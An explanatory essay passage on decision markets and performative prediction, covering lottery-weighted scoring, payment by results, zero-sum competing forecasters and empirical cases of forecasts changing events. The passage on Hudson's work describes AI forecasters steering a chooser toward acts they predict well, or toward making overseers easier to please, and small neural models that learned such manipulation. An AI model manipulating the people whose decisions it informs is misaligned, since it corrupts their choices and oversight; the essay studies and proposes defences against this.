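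The city's records show how large the difference can be. Suppose traders can buy two tickets that each pay 1 if there is a shortage. The first is refunded if the city does not restrict, and the second is refunded if it does. The council looks at its snow survey and then decides as it always has. Traders who know everything in the table except what this winter was like should pay 0.275 for the first ticket and 0.27 for the second. These prices are right for the bets on offer, so nobody can make money by correcting them, but they are no use for deciding whether to restrict.

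Hanson replies that this bias arises only if the decision makers know something that the traders don't. If the council published its survey before trading closed, the prices after a dry winter would be 0.3 and 0.9, and the city would restrict. The council could also bind itself to follow the prices whatever its survey shows, so that restriction would no longer be a sign of a dry winter. Traders who had not seen the survey would then pay 0.175 and 0.55, and the city would restrict every year, paying only 0.1 a year more than if it had used the survey properly.

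This seems a good answer for futarchy itself, where the prices determine the decision, but a much weaker one where officials treat the prices as advice and still use their own judgement. Early prices can also be biased even if the final prices aren't. For example, a trader in January may expect the city to restrict only if traders in February have heard about a dry winter.

Binding the city to the prices also brings back the earlier problem. If the city restricts every year, it refunds every ticket on an unrestricted year, so nobody has any reason to keep the price of those tickets accurate.

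### Trying the worse act

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every act only if every act has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the city is certain to restrict, and two forecasters agree about restricted years but disagree about unrestricted ones. For any given report, both forecasters expect the same payment. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't match both of their beliefs.

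Their solution is to choose by lottery and to divide the score by the probability of the act that the lottery picks. Suppose the city restricts with a probability of 0.95. In restricted years it divides the forecaster's squared loss by 0.95. In unrestricted years it divides by 0.05, which multiplies her loss by 20. If she is honest, her expected loss is

0.95 × (0.09/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.24/0.05) = 0.33.

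The probabilities cancel, so she faces the full expected loss on both forecasts every year. She gains nothing by persuading the city to change the lottery, and she does best by being honest about both acts. The city can set the lottery after reading the forecasts, as long as it gives each act some chance.

Chen and colleagues compare the city to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on them. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to the less likely ones.

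But a 5% trial rate costs the city an average of 0.18 a year, because not restricting costs 3.6 more than restricting. At that rate, the forecast for unrestricted years is tested about once in twenty years, so a forecaster with a ten-year contract has a 60% chance of never facing that test. The part of her yearly loss that comes from the unrestricted forecast averages 0.24 but has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so her pay will depend mostly on luck.

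The city also learns very slowly. Suppose a rival forecaster puts the chance of a shortage without restrictions at only 0.1. If she is right, the city is wasting 1.4 a year on restrictions. But one unrestricted year without a shortage is only 2.25 times as likely if the chance is 0.1 as it is if the chance is 0.6. If the city had twenty similar districts with separate water supplies, the same rate of trials per district would give it about one trial a year.

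If the city believes a forecaster who is too optimistic about unrestricted years, it stops restricting and soon discovers the mistake through shortages. If the forecaster is too pessimistic about those years, the city keeps restricting and never finds out, so trials are most useful for acts that look bad.

A lottery also removes the confounder, because its outcome doesn't depend on the winter. If the city knows how often it restricted after each kind of winter, it can use the same weights to correct its old records. It divides the shortages in restricted dry years, which make up 45% of all years, by 0.9, and those in restricted wet years, which make up 5%, by 0.1. The result is 0.45 × 0.3/0.9 + 0.05 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.175, which is the true shortage rate if the city always restricts. Boeken and colleagues point out that the method needs these probabilities to be known or estimated without bias,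 and say it is unclear whether unbiased estimates exist.

This partly answers Herrmann's question. If the city runs trials, it can use the weighted losses in place of the losses it can't observe and give more weight to the forecasters with lower totals. Without trials, the city can't use any weighting method to find out which forecaster is right about an act it never takes.

A city may find it hard to keep its promise to hold the lottery. Chen and colleagues accept that a promise to do something known to be bad may not be credible. Voters would probably not forgive a council that caused a shortage by acting on a random number. If a single unrestricted year could permanently contaminate the aquifer, the city shouldn't run the trial at all.

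The weights also complicate trading. A ticket normally has a fixed payout, but here the payout depends on a lottery whose probabilities the city may not have set at the time of the trade. Chen and colleagues left this problem open. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes a design that gives traders the same expected payoff as the scoring rule, although the spread of their actual payoffs may differ. The market's organiser might also have to make a very large payment after an unlikely act. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

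### Paying a share of the result

The city could avoid trials by paying for good results instead of accurate forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a chooser who asks one expert to recommend an act and predict what will happen if she takes it, and who then follows the recommendation. Hudson explains, as do Boeken and colleagues, that an expert whose pay rises in proportion to the chooser's utility will recommend the act that is best for her.

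In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster could receive 1 for a success and nothing for a failure. The forecaster would then expect to earn 0.5 by reporting honestly, but only 0.25 by persuading the chooser to take the second act. Their impossibility result does not apply because the payment is not symmetric between success and failure.

A forecaster paid only for results has no reason to be precise, because she earns the same from any forecasts that lead the city to restrict, whether she says 0.1 and 0.6 or 0.3 and 0.9. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small payment for accuracy fixes this for the act taken. Suppose the city measures its utility as 1 minus a tenth of its cost, so that restricting has an expected utility of 0.76 and not restricting 0.4. The city pays the forecaster this utility plus 0.3 × (1 − squared loss). If the city doesn't restrict, her expected pay is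 at most 0.7, even with a perfect accuracy score, so she can't gain by steering it away from restriction. Once it restricts, she earns most by forecasting 0.1. To set the bonus, the city needs to know that the expected utilities of the two acts differ by more than 0.3, but not which is higher.

If the chooser only wants success, a single payment rule can encourage a forecaster both to report chances accurately and to favor the act most likely to succeed. Suppose she gives the chosen act a probability p of success, and receives 2p − p² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. If the true chance is q, her expected payment is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q². Because q² increases with q, she also wants the chooser to take the act with the highest chance of success.

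Hudson objects that the chooser has to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult, especially when the forecaster is a powerful AI system. The objection is weaker if the chooser can wait and judge only the outcome that occurs. A council may find it easier to say how bad last year was than to value every possible year. But Hudson points out that some outcomes may change what the chooser wants or her ability to report it honestly. If a forecaster's pay depended on the council's satisfaction, she would gain from policies that made the council easier to please.

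Payment by results also covers only one expert. Chen and colleagues leave open how several experts could combine their views and share the credit.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes paying two or more forecasters based on their accuracy relative to each other. With two, each receives her own score on the chosen act minus the other's. The payments always add up to zero. If an act is easy to predict, it raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the chooser towards it.

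In Hudson's main version, the chooser handles disagreements by using the more favourable of the two forecasts for each act and then taking the act that looks best. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances in Othman and Sandholm's example, 0.5 for the first act and 0.25 for the second. If both are honest, the chooser takes the first act and each forecaster receives zero.

If one forecaster falsely says 0.2 for the first act and the other says 0.5, the chooser relies on the 0.5 and takes that act. The false forecast has an expected squared loss 0.09 higher than the honest one, so the forecaster who gave it loses 0.09. If both say 0.2, the chooser takes the second act and both receive zero. But either could then gain 0.09 by honestly saying 0.5 for the first act, because the chooser would take it. A forecaster also loses by exaggerating. If she says 0.6 for the second act, the chooser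 takes it, and a rival who honestly says 0.25 gains about 0.12.

The general proof works the same way. In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can do better by changing her report alone. Each can get zero by copying the other, and the payments sum to zero, so both must expect zero. If one forecaster overrates an act enough for the chooser to take it, or underrates the best act, the other can expect more than zero by telling the truth. So in every equilibrium, both forecasters are honest about the best act and the chooser takes it. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

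The result limits how much a forecaster can lie about the acts the chooser rejects, but it doesn't guarantee honesty about them. In the original water example, both forecasters give 0.1 for restricted years. Suppose one of them exaggerates the chance of a shortage in unrestricted years, where the truth is 0.6. To expose her, the other would have to persuade the city not to restrict, which means forecasting less than 0.24 for those years. That forecast would be wrong by more than 0.36. The second forecaster benefits only if the first is wrong by even more, so any exaggeration up to 0.96 can go unexposed.

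Hudson considers a rule that would make forecasters honest about every act. The chooser takes an act the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the act that looks best on their forecasts. But even a slight difference between two honest forecasts could then commit her to a terrible act. A more practical version uses a lottery limited to acts she would be willing to take if she knew the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues require every act to have some chance of being chosen. Under Hudson's limited lottery, the city could rule out an act that might ruin its aquifer, but it would then have no guarantee of honest forecasts about that act.

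If there are many possible acts, the chooser can split them in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better half, and repeat. Ten rounds are enough to find the best of 1,000 kinds of restriction.

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one of the energy company's two forecasters is wrong about solar. They agree that wind has a 2/5 chance of making a profit, but one believes that solar has a 2/3 chance, while the other knows that it has 1/3. The company goes by the more favourable forecast and chooses solar, which is the worse investment. If it averaged the forecasts, solar would still look better, at 1/2. The better-informed forecaster has been honest, but she profits from her rival's mistake and has no reason to steer the company towards wind. If the company makes many such decisions, the rival may learn from her losses,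 but that will not improve the first decision.

Hudson also tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. A simulated chooser had eight acts with eight possible outcomes, and a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. One training method rewarded forecasting models for their accuracy on the chosen act and let them account for how their forecasts affected the choice. These models became very accurate about the acts they steered the chooser towards. Their accuracy across all acts rose at first and then fell sharply, and the chooser's utility stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both measures continued to rise.

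In a second experiment, Hudson took models that had already learned to manipulate the chooser and retrained them. Training a model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well at reducing the manipulation as training it on forecasts that could not affect the choice. When Hudson switched off random parts of the network so that the two copies' forecasts differed slightly, the manipulation fell faster and further. Hudson suspects this was because the chooser tried a wider range of acts. The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule or averaged the forecasts. They are encouraging, but two versions of one network disagree much less than human experts with different data, so the experiments are only a mild test of what happens when forecasters know different things.

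Forecasters with a stake in the decision are a further difficulty. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster gains 0.09 by telling the truth when the other does not. If both would gain more than that from the second act, they can both report 0.2 for the first, and neither has a reason to correct the other. The chooser would also have to offset their outside interests, for example with the deductions that Boutilier proposes.

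## Finding out whether forecasts change events

A city needs conditional forecasts only if its acts affect the chance of a shortage, and a list of past forecasts and shortages can't show whether they do. Suppose forecaster A gave a 0.6 chance of a shortage every year for twenty years, and there were two shortages. This record fits a mild climate, with a 0.1 chance of a shortage whatever anybody does, in which case A is a poor forecaster. It also fits A being right about years without restrictions, with the city lowering the chance by imposing restrictions every year because it believed her.

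A record of the city's acts would help. If the city never restricted, the second explanation is wrong. If it always restricted, both remain possible, because nobody has seen an unrestricted year.

Accurate forecasts can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose shortages followed 10% of the forecasts of 0.1 and 90% of the forecasts of 0.9. The forecaster may have known which years would be dry, or households may have caused shortages by hoarding water whenever she said 0.9. King and Mertens point out that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

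A well-known Ebola forecast shows the same difficulty. In the summer of 2014, it projected up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015, but the true number was far lower. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists the forecast as one that may have been self-defeating, because people later credited it with setting off the international response. The low number of cases doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it assumed no further intervention. The low number also doesn't show that the forecast had any influence, since the response might have come anyway.

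To measure how a forecast influences an event, researchers need cases where the forecast, or the act that followed it, varied for reasons unrelated to the event's other causes.

### Publishing forecasts at random

The simplest method is to choose at random whether to publish each forecast. In the example of the water-saving households, publishing a forecast of 0.4 reduces shortages from 60% of years to 40%. A standard test would need about 94 years with the forecast published and 94 with it withheld to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Twenty districts with separate water supplies could provide that many cases in about ten years, but only if households in one district don't hear the forecasts for another. If they do, they will react even where the city has published nothing, and the effect will look smaller than it is.

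A lottery of this kind measures only the effect of the forecasts the forecaster happened to give. To find out how people would react to a forecast of 0.2 or 0.8, an experimenter has to announce those numbers whether or not she believes them. Rosenthal and Jacobson did something similar when they picked pupils at random and described them as likely to bloom. King and Mertens note that such effects are generally difficult to study without misleading people.

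Two large trials avoided deception by randomising which schools received an early warning system, a tool that forecasts which students are likely to drop out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) summarises both. The first, run by the US Department of Education in 2014, covered 73 schools with about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, and about half of the schools received a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absenteeism than the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system in the first trial also reduced course failure, which Perdomo and colleagues do not mention.

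Schools in the first trial had considerable trouble adopting the systems. The mostly null results may therefore mean that few teachers acted on the predictions, not that acting on them doesn't help.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Forecasters who give a candidate a high chance of winning may persuade some people that voting is pointless. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this with a game that 1,171 people played for five rounds each. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast of each team's vote share and its probability of winning. The researchers said these figures came from a poll of the players, but had chosen them at random.

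Players voted less often as the probability moved away from 50%. A probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, though it ranged only from 40% to 60%.

The difference may come from how people read the two kinds of number. In a separate survey experiment with 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described a candidate as likely to get 55% of the vote or as having an 87% chance of winning, which were equivalent under their assumptions. People shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those shown the chance of winning expected 64.6%. But about 93% of people in every group said they would vote, and the researchers found only tentative signs that extreme probabilities lowered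 this number.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues report field experiments in which researchers told people that a race was close. Turnout rose among those they reached by telephone, but postcards with the same message had no detectable effect, perhaps because many people never read them.

The experiments are good evidence that forecasts can discourage voting, but only weak evidence that they changed the result in 2016. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts could have hurt Hillary Clinton that year, because the audience for them leaned left and most of them had her well ahead. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, so a turnout gap of less than half a percent between the two candidates' supporters would have been enough to decide the state. However, the game showed no difference between players whose team was ahead and those whose team was behind,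 and if both sides' supporters stay home equally often, the result doesn't change.

### Cases on either side of a threshold

When people act only on forecasts on one side of a cut-off, researchers can compare cases just above it with cases just below. This method, called regression discontinuity, requires no lottery. It assumes that the two groups would have had nearly the same outcomes if people had acted the same way in both, and that nothing else changes at the cut-off.

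If a city restricted water use whenever the average of A's and B's forecasts was above 1/3, it would have many years on each side of that cut-off, because the average stays close to 1/3. Shortages would follow in about 10% of the years just above the cut-off and 60% of the years just below it. The restrictions can explain this gap, which is too large to result from a difference of a percentage point or two in the forecast.

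The comparison could still mislead the city if dry years came in runs. A shortage raises the average, so the years just above the cut-off would tend to be drier than those just below, and restriction would look less effective than it is.

Perdomo and colleagues applied this method to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. Beginning in 2012, the state gave each public middle school student a score, their estimated probability of graduating from high school on time. It labelled students high-risk if their score was below about 0.755, low-risk if above about 0.815, and moderate-risk in between. The state advised schools to help high-risk students first. The researchers compared students whose scores were within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that used the system at least once a year.

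| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates suggest that a warning helped students graduate, which would make the forecasts self-defeating, as the state intended. But both intervals include zero. If the true effect of the high-risk label is 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed about four times as many students near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

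Farina and Perdomo cite this study as showing a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off, but the study did not establish one. Their theorem about mixtures of forecasts doesn't depend on the jump.

It is also unclear what the label led schools to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how they responded. If the label had little effect, that could be because schools did nothing or because what they tried didn't work.

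Comparing only the scores with the graduation records would probably overstate how much the warnings helped. Students graduated much more often than their scores implied. Among White students with a score of about 0.35, for example, about 80% graduated on time. An effect of 5 points is far too small to explain that gap of 45 points. Students with very low scores may have received more help than those near the cut-off, but it seems more likely that the scores were too low.

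### Late forecasts and mistaken ones

A forecast can't influence an event if nobody has time to react to it. So the city could ask its forecaster for two forecasts each year, one in spring and one when it is too late for households to save or hoard enough water to matter. Suppose shortages follow 60% of her late forecasts of 0.6, but only 30% of her spring forecasts of 0.6. Forecasting further ahead is harder, but a good forecaster allows for this by staying closer to the long-run average. The longer lead time therefore shouldn't make her high forecasts consistently too high, but households saving water in response to them would.

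This test assumes that she would be equally well calibrated at both times if nobody reacted. But she might be good at reading a reservoir gauge and bad at judging mountain snow. The late forecast also reflects any water households have already saved, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had saved none.

It is easy to misjudge how late a forecast must be released to avoid affecting the event. American television networks have announced presidential winners while people on the West Coast were still voting, and Westwood and colleagues report that most studies found small but meaningful effects on turnout there. They also cite research based on a change in French voting rules, which found that turnout in some overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released.

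Mistaken forecasts sometimes provide accidental experiments, and markets can react to them within minutes. On the night of the 2018 US elections, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model handled partial vote counts incorrectly. Soon afterwards, the implied probability on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts influenced markets. Little else was happening at that hour to explain the rise in yields, but traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own.

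An invented poll avoids this problem because it contains no information about what voters think. In 2017 an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently invented, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. The price of a PredictIt share that would pay $1 if she won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and ended the day at 70. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. This single case suggests that a published number can move a market without real news behind it, but it doesn't show that the poll affected the election.

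### Accurate predictions that harm patients

People often check a forecasting model by testing whether it stays accurate once it is in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a medical model can pass this test because its use harms patients.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients for whom a model predicts the longest survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but they are also the ones who benefit from radiotherapy.

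Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, with these chances of surviving for six months:

| Tumour | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model's predictions match the hospital's past records exactly. If the hospital now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 0.5, it stops treating those with fast-growing tumours, and the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80.

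The AUC, a common measure of accuracy in medicine, is here the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups. The average squared loss also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22. In simulations in which treatment helped patients on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

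A useful model can look worse for the opposite reason. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 people with a 0.4 chance of a heart attack and another 100 with a 0.1 chance. A hospital that previously treated neither group starts giving the first a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, and the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Someone who monitored only accuracy might withdraw this model and keep the one that harmed cancer patients.

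In the cancer example, a calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts a 0.4 chance of survival for patients who now have a 0.2 chance. But the usual remedy is to refit the model, which would then correctly predict 0.2, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment those patients need.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital's new policy hasn't changed the outcome. Such a model can still be useful for decisions, although they conclude that it can't. If the hospital had instead stopped treating patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same, the predictions would have remained correct, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

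A hospital that knows its past policy can learn more from a change in accuracy. If it used to treat everyone and now withholds a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, a rise in AUC suggests that the new policy is doing harm. A fall in AUC suggests benefit if the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats patients at high risk. These rules hold in the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, with two groups of patients and a past policy that treated both alike. A hospital choosing between two models should still compare how patients fare under each, ideally in a randomised trial, because the more accurate model may lead to worse treatment.

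### Rational forecasts that look biased

Economists often treat forecasts that are consistently too high or too low as evidence that the forecaster is irrational or minds errors in one direction more than in the other. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) suggests that a forecaster who only wants to minimise squared loss may also make such forecasts if she is unsure how strongly policy will respond to them.

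Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2%, and the forecaster knows that it will be 5% if the bank does nothing. The bank will either do nothing or lower inflation by the full gap between her forecast and 2%, and she thinks each is equally likely.

If she forecasts 4%, inflation will be 5% or 3%. The average is 4%, so her forecast is unbiased, with an expected squared loss of 1. If she forecasts 3.8%, inflation will be 5% or 3.2%. The average is 4.1%, so her forecast is too low by 0.3 points, but her expected loss is 0.9, the lowest possible. The lower forecast leads to a smaller response, which makes inflation less variable.

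For the same reason, her forecasts are too high when inflation would otherwise be below 2%, so they always err towards the bank's target. If she knew the bank would close exactly half the gap, she would forecast 4% and be right. Probability forecasts are different, because a forecaster can gain by exaggerating to the water-saving households even if she knows exactly how they will react.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare their theory with inflation forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve between 1980 and 2019. The forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, inflation rose about one point for each extra point in the forecast, as it should if forecasts are unbiased. By the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation, and later there was no clear relationship. The theory can produce all of these patterns, but it can produce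 so many that the data support it only weakly. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu say that other causes may have contributed.

The theory shows that a bank shouldn't simply correct a forecaster's past bias. If the bank reads 3.8% as 4.1% and responds to the higher figure, average inflation will be 3.95%, so the corrected forecast will be too high.

It also matters whose forecast the bank followed when it built up the record. Suppose one forecaster says 4% and another says 3.8%.

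| Forecast the bank follows | Expected loss of 4% | Expected loss of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 3.8% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The 4% forecast has the lower loss on the resulting inflation, whichever forecast the bank follows. But if each forecast is judged on the inflation that would result from the bank following it, the 3.8% forecast has the lower loss, at 0.90 against 1.00. External regret uses the first comparison, and policy regret uses the second.

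The bank aims to keep inflation near 2%, so it may not want to use either comparison. The average squared distance from that target is 5.0 when the bank follows the forecast of 4%, and 5.2 when it follows the shaded forecast of 3.8%. Shading improves the forecaster's score by weakening the bank's response, which leaves inflation further from the target.
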